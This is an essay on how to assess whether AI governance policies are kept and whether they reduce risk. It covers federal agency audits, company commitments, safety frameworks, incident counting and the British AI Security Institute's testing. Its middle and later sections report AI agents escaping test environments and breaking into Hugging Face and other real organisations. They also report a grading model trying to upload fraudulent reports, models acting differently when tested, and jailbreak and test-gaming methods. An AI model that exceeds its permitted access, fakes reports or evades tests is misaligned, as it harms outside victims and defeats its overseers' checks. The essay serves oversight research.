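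### From 12% to 86%

A follow-up two years later looked much better. Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, contrasted the 12% of agencies that had published plans in the first audit with 86% that had done so under a newer mandate from the Biden administration. Agencies did improve, but the two percentages measure different things:

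| | First audit | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| **What agencies had to publish** | A plan for regulating AI | A plan for governing their own use of AI, or a statement that they used none |
| **Agencies counted** | 41 with regulatory powers, including 19 independent regulators | 35: 24 major agencies and 11 large independent ones |
| **Published** | 5 (12%) | 30 (86%) |
| **Time since the deadline** | About 18 months | Less than a month |

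The comparison is fairer if it is limited to agencies that appear in both sets, as all 15 cabinet departments do. Three of them had published plans by the time of the first audit, and all 15 had by October 2024. That is a large improvement, even allowing for the different task. But only 55 of the 266 agencies that the follow-up examined, or 21%, had published a plan or a statement.

Wang and colleagues also read the plans that 42 agencies filed. Twenty-five agencies reported that they were developing guidance on generative AI, 14 mentioned safeguards and oversight for it, and nine explained how the safeguards worked. Staffing was also thin, since 89% of the chief AI officers whom agencies had named publicly already held another senior job.

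President Trump rescinded the Biden order behind this mandate, and OMB replaced the accompanying memorandum in April 2025. An assessor should code duties that had not yet come due as withdrawn or replaced rather than as failures, since agencies could not be expected to follow rules that no longer existed.

### An inventory is not an audit

In September 2025 Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), listed the AI duties that federal agencies had at that time. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), counted 94 that applied across government or affected all of it. GAO did not test whether agencies had carried out these duties, so the count only shows how many there were to check.

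The same report has some evidence on delivery. In December 2023 GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies on meeting existing AI requirements. By July 2025 three agencies had carried out four of them, and the other 16 had carried out none. By contrast, GAO had found that agencies fully implemented all 13 of the duties it selected from those due in March 2024 under Biden's order, according to Wang and colleagues. The two results are compatible because the recommendations addressed work that agencies had already neglected, while the 13 duties were recent and the White House was watching the deadlines.

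GAO can question officials and see documents that university researchers can't, so its audits should be able to verify whether more duties were carried out. But officials at OMB and the White House science office declined to meet with GAO staff for the 2025 report, although the science office sent written comments.

### The deadline of April 2026

OMB's new memorandum gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to add safeguards to their "high-impact" uses of AI or end those uses. The safeguards included testing before deployment, monitoring for harm, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. The news site FedScoop then asked 28 agencies what they had done. According to its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in all nine compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses, such as software that helps doctors review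 colonoscopies. It had also retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage.

Elsewhere, agencies' statements did not always match their records. NASA reported that its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that monitoring was still in development and that nobody had completed an independent review. The Departments of Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had posted no updated inventory. Homeland Security was using a facial recognition app in law enforcement at the time. A partial government shutdown had limited the department's work for more than 50 days, but agencies had known about the deadline for a year.

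The Department of Energy instead reclassified two uses, including Microsoft's Copilot office assistant, as not high-impact, which exempted them from the safeguards. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. Reclassification can raise a compliance rate without adding any safeguards. If an agency has three high-impact uses and only one complies, reclassifying the other two raises its rate from 33% to 100%. These decisions may well be correct, since an office assistant is not obviously dangerous, but assessors should still keep reclassified uses in the table, under "declared out of scope", and ask why they were reclassified.

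### What companies promised the White House

Voluntary commitments by companies should be checked in the same way, but they are usually vaguer than orders to agencies, and no auditor has a right to see the companies' files. Seven companies made eight commitments at the White House in July 2023, and nine more companies had joined by July 2024. The commitments covered testing, information sharing, the security of model weights, rewards for people who report flaws, labels for AI-generated content, public reporting, research on risks to society, and the use of AI on major social problems.

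*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For the commitment to secure model weights, for example, the indicators were whether a company had cybersecurity practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights. Two researchers scored each of the 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

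The average score was about 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The averages for particular commitments and indicators need some interpretation:

| Commitment or indicator | Average | What explains it |
|---|---|---|
| **Belonging to a forum for sharing information** | 100% | All 16 companies had joined a consortium run by the American AI safety institute |
| **Labelling AI-generated audio and images** | 92% | Half the companies made no such models and got the points anyway |
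| **Rewarding people who report flaws** | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| **Securing model weights** | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |
| **Sharing non-public information with government** | 12.5% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic qualified, through their agreements with the institute |

The paper also gives 22.9% for weight security in one place, but the scores it reports for individual companies fit the 17% in its abstract.

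A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published about themselves, and only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish anything. This matters most for weight security, because a company that describes its defences in detail may help a thief. Still, at least one company had disclosed enough to satisfy each of the three indicators, so some disclosure must be possible. The low average shows that the public had little basis for trusting the promise, not that the weights were unprotected.

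The researchers stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024, so the scores do not cover the models and policies of the past two years. The scores are best treated as a baseline, and a new audit could reuse the indicators to measure what has changed. The researchers also suggested an easy improvement for future commitments, which is for each company to publish a report six months after signing that explains what it did and what it would have done anyway.

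### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models, and four others joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Signatories also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risk below those thresholds, as quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

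Sources give different totals for the companies that did not publish a framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that eight of the 20 signatories did not. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies that published one and six that did not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The difference comes from IBM and Samsung, which both fit the code "partly done". IBM summarised its existing practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

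Counting frameworks does not show what they commit companies to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the range was from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. A framework that combined the best provision any company had adopted on each criterion would have scored 54%. The criteria are deliberately ambitious, so a low score does not mean a company broke the Seoul commitments. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had also helped write the third-placed framework, from the Emirati company G42.

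For an auditor, their more useful finding is that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. A company that has promised only to consider a pause can hardly break that promise. Because Stelling and colleagues scored the text of the frameworks, a company could also earn credit for promises it did not keep. They noted that xAI had released its Grok 4 model without a report on the model's evaluations, although xAI's framework promised to share the results.

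The most recent assessment, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), uses evidence up to 3 June and covers nine companies, seven of which had signed at Seoul. Two of the seven, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), still had no published framework more than two years later. The index lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still implementing theirs, and Anthropic and Meta as having substantially implemented theirs. For Anthropic, the evidence was the company's own survey answer, which an auditor should record as a claim until someone outside the company has checked it.

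The index's expert reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Some had made a pause depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the same finding, but it relied on the same reviewers, so it adds no independent support. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI, which is a reason to check its judgements against the companies' frameworks.

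Promises are hard to check because the texts keep changing. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic issued a new version of its framework in February 2026, two more in April and another in May, and has since reached version 3.4. A company that loosens a rule and then follows the looser version will pass an audit against the current text. To catch this, an auditor needs saved copies of each version and should compare a decision with both the rule in force when it was made and the original commitment made in Seoul.

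### A binding law with little to show

A legally binding promise is not necessarily easier to check. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission a yearly independent bias audit, publish the results and notify applicants. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audit results and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Some of the employers were not hiring in the city at the time. Among the 267 that had open jobs there, the students found 14 reports and 12 notices, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. By either count, about one employer in twenty had published an audit.

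Nobody could tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law. Some may not have used such a tool. The law also applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Two employers with identical software could reach opposite conclusions, depending on how much weight they gave its scores. Others may have sent notices by email, hidden the report deep in a website, or commissioned an audit and decided not to publish it. *Null Compliance* is named after this situation, in which an outsider can find compliance but can't establish non-compliance.

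The published audits are also hard to interpret. They compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio is 0.7, below the 0.8 that American employers often use as a rule of thumb for possible discrimination. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. That may mean the tools were fair, or that employers with worse results didn't publish them, since a bad ratio could lead to a lawsuit that costs far more than the fine.

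The state's auditor later examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems among the same 32. Enforcement depended on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department has agreed to carry out most of the state's recommendations.

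The state's auditors could see how the department handled cases, which the students could not. But they too examined only companies that had already published something, so little is known about the many employers that published nothing. A frontier AI law could have the same weakness if it applied only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation and only the developer knew how much had been used. The remedy is to let a regulator demand records from companies that claim to be exempt, or at least to make those companies file a short public statement of their reasons.

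### When full compliance means little

A government may keep all its promises because they were easy to keep. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this argument about treaties in a 1996 article. Other scholars, notably Abram and Antonia Chayes, had observed that countries generally keep their treaty promises with little threat of punishment. These scholars thought most violations came from unclear rules or a lack of capacity, and concluded that enforcement mattered less than many people supposed.

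Downs and his co-authors replied that countries may comply with a treaty because it requires little beyond what they would have done anyway. They called a treaty deep if it required countries to act very differently from how they would have acted without it. The deeper the treaty, the more a country usually gains by cheating, and the stronger the enforcement has to be. Compliance with shallow treaties therefore doesn't show that countries would comply with deep ones without enforcement.

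Both explanations apply to AI policy. Lawrence and colleagues attributed federal agencies' poor results to vague instructions and shortages of staff, expertise and committed leadership, much as the Chayeses would have expected. Developers have plenty of skilled staff, so when they break a promise, the more likely reason is the cost of keeping it.

An assessor can correct for shallow promises in the same way as for research grants, by leaving out whatever would have happened anyway. In this invented example, ten developers make two promises:

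| Promise | Would have done it anyway | Did it | Compliance | Change due to the promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Describe each new model's abilities in public** | 9 | 10 | 100% | 1 developer |
| **Let outside testers delay a release** | 0 | 4 | 40% | 4 developers |

The promise with the worse compliance rate changed the behavior of four times as many developers. It probably also did more for safety per developer, since a delay leaves time to fix a dangerous flaw. The assessor should weight each change by its likely effect on the risk before adding the changes up.

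One way to estimate what companies would have done anyway is to look at what they did before they signed. Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul commitments, so the commitment to publish one required little change. Another way is to look at similar companies that didn't sign, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. The Future of Life Institute found no published framework from either. This suggests the commitment had some effect on the signatories, although companies willing to sign were probably more willing to write frameworks anyway.

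Commercial incentives can also explain why a company did what it promised. All 16 companies in the White House study reported their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attributed to market forces, since a company has to describe a product to sell it. An assessor measuring the effect of the commitments would give that indicator almost no weight, and should exclude points for image labelling given to companies that never produced images.

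A promise can also have an effect when nothing visibly changes. A developer that already tests its models might have cut back under pressure from competitors if it had not promised to continue. Using its past behaviour as the baseline would then understate what the promise achieved.

The commitment to hold back a model whose risks a developer could not control was probably the deepest one made at Seoul, because keeping it could mean giving up a valuable product while rivals released theirs. The four leading developers have since loosened their own promises to pause. Downs and his co-authors would have predicted this of a demanding promise with no penalty for breaking it. An audit that only counted published frameworks would have given all four companies a perfect score.

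## Testing whether the risk fell

A developer can keep a demanding promise and still leave the public no safer, so the last question in the evidence grid is whether the risk itself fell. This is the hardest of the five questions to answer because catastrophes are rare, models' capabilities change from month to month, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the policy.

### What ten quiet years would show

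Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year, and that an effective policy would halve it to 0.5%. If each year is independent of the others, the chances of ten years without a catastrophe are:

if the policy has no effect: 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90.4%

if the policy halves the risk: 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 95.1%

The likelihood ratio is 95.1 divided by 90.4, or about 1.05. An assessor who began at even odds would now put the probability that the policy works at 51%. Doubling the odds would take about 138 quiet years.

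A catastrophe would be stronger evidence than a decade without one, but weaker than most people would expect. The chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is 9.6% if the policy has no effect and 4.9% if it halves the risk. A catastrophe would therefore roughly halve the odds that the policy works. An assessor who had put the probability at 50% would lower it to about 34%, so the policy might still have been a good one.

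Nuclear regulators face the same problem. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) points out that US reactor designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can wait long enough to check this, so engineers estimate the frequency from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. The paper proposes that AI developers make a similar case to regulators before going ahead, and suggests 1 in 100,000 as an illustrative limit on the risk of loss of control. But engineers know far more about how a reactor can fail than anyone knows about how a frontier model can fail.

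Before the Challenger disaster, space shuttles had returned from flights with damaged seals. The physicist Richard Feynman warned that avoiding catastrophe on those flights was "no guarantee that it will not [happen] the next time". A near miss can therefore be evidence of danger even when nobody gets hurt.

The calculation above also assumes that the underlying risk stays the same for ten years, which is unrealistic for AI. If more capable models double the risk from 1% to 2% while a policy halves it, the risk stays at 1%. Someone comparing the years before and after the policy would see no change, although the policy had halved the risk. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Capabilities improve quickly but evidence about risks emerges slowly, so acting early may entrench measures that don't work,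 and waiting for proof may leave people exposed.

More frequent events provide evidence faster. Suppose serious but survivable incidents happen 20 times a year without a policy and would happen 10 times a year with an effective one. If they occur independently, a year with exactly 10 incidents is about 21 times as likely if the policy works as if it doesn't. That is much more informative than a century without a catastrophe, but only about the smaller incidents. A policy could halve those without making the disaster people fear most any less likely.

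### The agents that left their test environments

Several such incidents came to light in the summer of 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running them on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, without the safeguards that block such work for ordinary users. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models got out through a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied it with code packages. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test and took them from its production database.

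The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found six in which they had broken into the real systems of three organisations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models had been asked to break into fictional companies and told that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments.

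In four of the six runs, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Claude extracted credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the real company's data. In another run, Claude published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. In the remaining run, it scanned roughly 9,000 targets before breaking into one company's application.

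The newest of the three models stopped once it found evidence that its target was real, while the oldest carried on. Anthropic warns against reading much into this, because the runs were not a controlled comparison. Each model also faced a different scenario, and the newest was involved in only one run.

### How hard the safeguards are to break

An assessor can measure how long skilled testers need to get around a model's safeguards instead of counting disasters. Testers can repeat the test with each new model, so the assessor doesn't have to wait years for a result.

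Testers also improve over time, which makes it harder to tell whether the risk fell. In a hypothetical example, testers need 10 hours to break one model in January and 12 hours to break its successor in July. Using their July techniques, they can break the January model in four hours. The new safeguards therefore take three times as long to break as the old ones with the same techniques, but an attacker in July needs only two hours longer than an attacker in January did. A government should publish both comparisons, because the one using the same techniques measures what the developer achieved, and the one between January and July measures how much protection the public has.

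Even a perfect score would have revealed little about the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI had left its usual safeguards off for the test. The measure also does not cover stolen models or open models whose users have removed the safeguards.

A developer could game these tests by blocking the attacks that testers used last time while leaving close variants open, or by hiring weaker testers or giving them less time. Testers can guard against this by keeping some attacks secret and reporting how many hours they spent. It is harder to correct for a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, which means dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

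### How long a fix takes

The time from finding a problem to fixing it shows whether a developer acts on warnings. If a policy requires developers to report flaws to a regulator, for instance, this interval should shorten. But the result depends heavily on when the clock starts:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **Earliest known sign** | Late May: staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission | April: the first break-in, which nobody noticed |
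| **Warning that prompted an investigation** | 27 June | 23 July |
| **Response** | Tests continued, and agents were still breaking into systems on 19 July | Stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July |
| **Time since the earliest sign** | More than seven weeks | At least 12 weeks |
| **Time since the warning** | At least three weeks | Less than a day |

Anthropic looks much faster if its response is timed from the warning, but slower if it is timed from the earliest sign. OpenAI's record has a different weakness, which is that its staff traced the 27 June alert to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, but decided that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

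The usual measure leaves out the time before anyone finds the problem. OpenAI did not learn that its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week later, according to Fortune (2026). *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company took months to learn of that hack. Victims may not notice either. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations whose systems its models had entered, and neither had detected anything.

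A developer could make its repair times look better by logging a flaw only once a repair is ready, or by fixing many trivial flaws quickly while leaving a serious one open. An assessor should therefore ask when each problem began, was found and was fixed, and how old the oldest open serious flaw is. Someone other than the developer should then repeat the attack, because a flaw marked as fixed may still be exploitable.

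### Why a rising count is hard to read

A count of serious incidents comes closest to measuring harm, but it has to be divided by the amount of use. Three incidents in Anthropic's 141,006 runs is about two per 100,000. Counting incidents makes more sense here than counting runs, because four of the six runs involved had the same cause.

Small numbers like these vary a lot by chance. If Anthropic improved nothing and ran another 141,006 similar tests, it would have about a 20% chance of seeing at most one incident and a 5% chance of seeing none. It could also cut the incident rate by almost 90% by adding a million easy tests to the total, which wouldn't prevent any break-ins. A rate from tests without normal safeguards also can't be applied to ordinary customers' use.

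A count of reported incidents depends on how much people use AI agents, how often the agents do serious harm, and how much of that harm somebody finds and reports. In these invented cases, reports double from 10 to 20 for very different reasons:

| | Agent tasks | Serious incidents per million tasks | Actual incidents | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting point** | 10 million | 4 | 40 | 25% | 10 |
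| **More use** | 20 million | 4 | 80 | 25% | 20 |
| **More harmful agents** | 10 million | 8 | 80 | 25% | 20 |
| **Better reporting** | 10 million | 4 | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| **Safer agents and full reporting** | 10 million | 2 | 20 | 100% | 20 |

In the last row, actual incidents have halved while reports have doubled. A critic who saw only the reports would condemn a successful policy.

OpenAI clearly changed its reporting. According to its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, on 16 September it published six reports and launched a voluntary scheme for disclosing misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that its developers had not authorised and would not have wanted. A month later its disclosure page listed 19 incidents, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, but most of them dated from May or June.

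Plotting incidents by the date they happened is better, but it makes the latest months look safer than they were. The four incidents that OpenAI added in mid-October all happened in June, and the company learned of three of them only in August or September. An assessor should expect the count for the autumn to keep growing into 2027. Some databases make it harder to sort incidents by date of harm. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, is dated 1 September, although the break-ins happened between April and July.

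The incidents on OpenAI's page also differ in severity. In one, an agent bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports on its findings. Both are worrying, but only the first involved somebody else's computer. British government testers recorded 19 unauthorised actions among OpenAI and Anthropic agents, according to *AI Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions in UK Cyber Tests* (Jungco, 2026), but that number means little without knowing how many runs there were and how serious each action was.

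OpenAI also changed several things at once. It blocked models from using the live internet during training and testing, which should reduce break-ins, and extended its monitoring to all of that activity, which should reveal more of them. The two changes have opposite effects on the number of break-ins detected, so that number alone cannot show whether either worked.

The easiest way to lower a count of incidents is to stop looking for them. Penalties can encourage this, because a company that reports a break-in may invite an investigation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the European Commission is considering whether to open formal proceedings against the two companies, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. A regulator can reduce this incentive by punishing concealment more heavily than the incident and by checking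 a random sample of a developer's logs.

### What drills can measure

A government can also run an emergency drill and time the response. Wasil and colleagues include emergency response capacity in the evidence a developer could offer for its safety. A drill might begin with a report that an AI agent has entered a hospital's network. The government would then measure how long the developer takes to find the right engineer, shut down the agent and warn the hospital.

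Drills test whether people can limit the damage from an emergency. They show almost nothing about how likely the emergency is, so people can perform excellently in a drill even while the risk is rising. Drills are also easy to stage for show. Managers who know the date can put their best staff on duty, and organisers can choose a scenario for which everyone already has instructions.

In June, OpenAI's monitoring software raised an alarm and its on-call staff investigated, but they failed to see how serious the alarm was. OpenAI would have passed a drill that tested only whether the alarm went off and staff investigated. A useful drill should therefore come without notice, start with an ambiguous signal, and require somebody on duty to decide whether to interrupt expensive work.

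Real incidents can provide similar evidence. According to OpenAI, Britain's AI Security Institute contained an incident during its own testing within about an hour of detecting it. That is a good response time, though it doesn't include how long the incident went undetected.

### Comparisons that could isolate a policy's effect

Even a reliable fall in one of these measures would leave the cause uncertain. Suppose incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic turn out to have dropped sharply after August 2026. The EU's AI Act might be the cause, since the European Commission gained powers to enforce it on 2 August. But OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach 12 days earlier, and both companies were already tightening their test environments. A simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the law from the effect of embarrassment over the breach.

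A better method is to compare developers that a policy covers with similar ones that it does not. Suppose covered developers cut their average repair time from 40 days to 20, while uncovered developers cut theirs from 50 to 40. The covered group improved by 20 days, but 10 of those probably reflect a general trend, so the policy's estimated effect is the other 10 days. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and it is valid only if the two groups would have improved by the same amount without the policy.

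That assumption is doubtful for AI. The large developers that bear the heaviest duties under California's SB 53 differ from smaller ones in many ways besides their legal duties. Policies also affect developers they don't cover. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed a breach, and a disclosure law that applied only to OpenAI could have prompted the same search. Anthropic's improvement would then make the law look less effective, because Anthropic would be in the comparison group.

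Staggered start dates allow another comparison. If a rule reaches some developers a year before others, those still waiting show what would have happened without it. New York cannot serve as this kind of comparison for California, although its law is due to take effect a year after California's did, because the largest developers sell the same models in both states and must already follow California's rules. A government institute with too few staff to inspect every developer at once could create a better comparison by choosing the order at random.

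Chance would still be a problem because there are so few developers. Suppose the institute picks two of the four leading companies at random for early inspection, and both then do better than the other two. There are six ways to choose two companies from four, so luck alone would produce this result one time in six. If it picked five companies out of ten, the chance of all five doing better than the rest by luck would be one in 252. The institute could get a larger sample by randomising individual flaws instead of companies. It should report every flaw to the developer, since holding one back could be dangerous, but it could choose at random which reports come with a deadline and a second inspection, to learn whether these measures speed up repairs.

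Thresholds allow a third kind of comparison, similar to the one between researchers who narrowly won or missed a grant. A model trained with just over 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in the California and New York laws, should be much like one trained with just under that amount, so a sharp difference in their safeguards could be due to the law. But very few models fall close to the threshold in any year, and developers who know the threshold could stop training just short of it. A cluster of models at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations would be good evidence that the law had changed developers' behaviour, but little evidence that it had made anyone safer.

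### What climate researchers could measure

Assessors can do more in climate policy, where the data are better. In a 2024 study in *Science*, *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, Annika Stechemesser and colleagues examined about 1,500 policies that 41 countries had adopted between 1998 and 2022. They first searched each country's emissions records for electricity, industry, buildings and transport, using an extended form of difference-in-differences together with machine learning to find abrupt falls that trends in other countries could not explain. They then checked which policies the country had introduced at around the same time.

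The study found 63 large cuts in emissions, which together totalled between 0.6 and 1.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Most followed a combination of measures. Bans and subsidies seldom produced a large cut on their own, while taxes and carbon prices sometimes did.

Dividing 63 by 1,500 does not give a success rate for climate policy, because several policies often contributed to one cut and the method could not detect a policy that lowered emissions slightly every year. The researchers also matched cuts to policies largely by timing, so they may have credited some policies with changes that had another cause. Still, the study is a strong test because the researchers looked for emissions cuts first and then for policies that might explain them, so a government could not get on the list by announcing a policy alone.

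Nobody could repeat the study for AI today. A tonne of carbon dioxide is the same in every country, and governments have estimated their emissions for decades. Newig could compare Germany's smog law with years of ozone readings. AI risk has no standard unit, and counts of AI incidents depend on what developers find and choose to disclose. Climate researchers could also compare 41 countries in four sectors, whereas a few companies make nearly all frontier models and offer each one in many countries. If a British policy makes a model safer, Americans who use it benefit too, so the United States is no longer a useful comparison.

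Governments could collect some of the missing data fairly cheaply. They could agree on a definition of a serious incident and require every large developer to report when each incident began, when somebody found it, and how many hours of agent activity the developer had examined. They should start collecting this data at least a year before the next major rule takes effect, so that assessors have a baseline.

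## Assessing the British and American AI safety institutes

The British and American AI safety institutes started out much alike in November 2023, and neither could make a developer hand over a model. Three years later the British institute still publishes test results regularly, while the American one has stopped publishing and has no permanent leader.

### What the British testers found

Britain's AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 frontier systems by December 2025, when it published its first overview of the results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Many of the results concern what models can do. In early 2024, models completed just over 10% of the hacking tasks the institute rated apprentice level, and by late 2025 they completed 50%. In biology, people without scientific training who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a sensitive laboratory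 procedure, compared with people who had only the internet.

Findings like these reduce risk only if somebody acts on them. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Adam Beaumont, then the institute's director, described exercises and briefings that prepared other parts of government for new AI capabilities (Beaumont, 2025). Outsiders can't see what officials did differently afterwards, so an assessor should classify this benefit as not publicly verifiable.

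The findings also go out of date quickly. In 2025 the institute's testers reported that models still struggled with realistic multi-stage attacks. By spring 2026 two models had completed one of its simulated attacks from start to finish, according to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stated that no model had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour in the institute's tests, but several agents showed such behaviour seven months later.

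The institute's work on safeguards could reduce risk more directly. Its testers pose as attackers and look for jailbreaks. By late 2025, they had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works for many kinds of harmful request, in every system they had tested. If they report a jailbreak to the developer, the developer can fix the weakness before a real attacker finds it.

### Repairs at OpenAI and Anthropic

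The best evidence that developers acted on the findings comes from two company posts of September 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes four months of British tests on the company's safeguards against biological misuse. The testers attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers tried again. They submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change its products, some to fix how it enforced its rules, and others to retrain the software that flags dangerous requests.

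Anthropic gave British and American testers several early versions of its safeguards. The testers found a range of weaknesses before and after release. In response to one of them, the company restructured its safeguards instead of only patching the flaw, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

This is close to the evidence an assessor would want, since it links particular government findings to particular repairs. But the companies wrote both accounts, and each had an interest in looking cooperative. Government statements add little independent support, because the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* refers readers to the two company posts, as does the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the American body. The accounts are believable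 mainly because they are specific and the companies had to admit weaknesses in their own products.

Some of the repairs probably reduced risk less than others. OpenAI had shown the testers internal documents and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts, so an ordinary attacker would have had much more trouble finding some of the same flaws. Neither company describes delaying a release because of a government finding.

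Beaumont wrote that the work with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, and that a separate exercise with the security company Gray Swan had identified 62,000. These counts cannot meaningfully be added together, because many people attacked AI agents in the Gray Swan exercise, and a great many of their attacks probably exploited the same weaknesses.

### The 40-fold difference

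The *Frontier AI Trends Report* also compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one, a reported difference of about 40 times.

The first figure is low because a weakness that worked on the earlier model had already been published, so the expert only had to find and apply it. For the later model, the expert had to develop a new attack. If nobody had published the weakness and the earlier model had taken two hours, the difference would have been 3.5 times, with no change to either model's safeguards. Ten minutes is still a fair measure of how little protection the earlier model gave, since real attackers can read published attacks too. But the ratio depends too heavily on one publication to measure progress in general.

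The comparison also covers only two models, which the institute does not name and which may come from different developers. Biological misuse is one of the risks that developers guard against most heavily. Safeguards improved much less in other areas, and simple, widely available methods could still bypass those of some recent models.

Even if the 40-fold difference were typical, developers would probably deserve most of the credit. The institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort and resources that companies put into them. Its data also suggest that more capable models are not automatically harder to attack, since capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack in a public competition (R² = 0.097).

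The British institute can influence how much effort developers make, but so can lawsuits, business customers and the companies' own frameworks. OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours of other testing on its biological safeguards. To estimate the institute's contribution, an assessor would need to know what the flaws were, who first reported each one, and how long the same attack took before and after the repair.

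OpenAI's account offers a somewhat better comparison because it follows one company's safeguards over time. The British testers concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger during the collaboration. By the end, anyone developing a universal attack would have set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned them. The comparison still doesn't separate the effect of the British tests from that of the other tests.

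The hours measured in 2025 also do not describe current protection, because testers' techniques have improved. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### An accident in the institute's own tests

In July 2026 the institute itself exposed members of the public to risk. Its staff ran an exercise 122 times with seven models to compare two simulated networks that AI agents had to break into. In 10 of the runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026).

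| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's Mythos 5** | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| **OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol** | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| **Five other models** | 44 | 0 | 0 |

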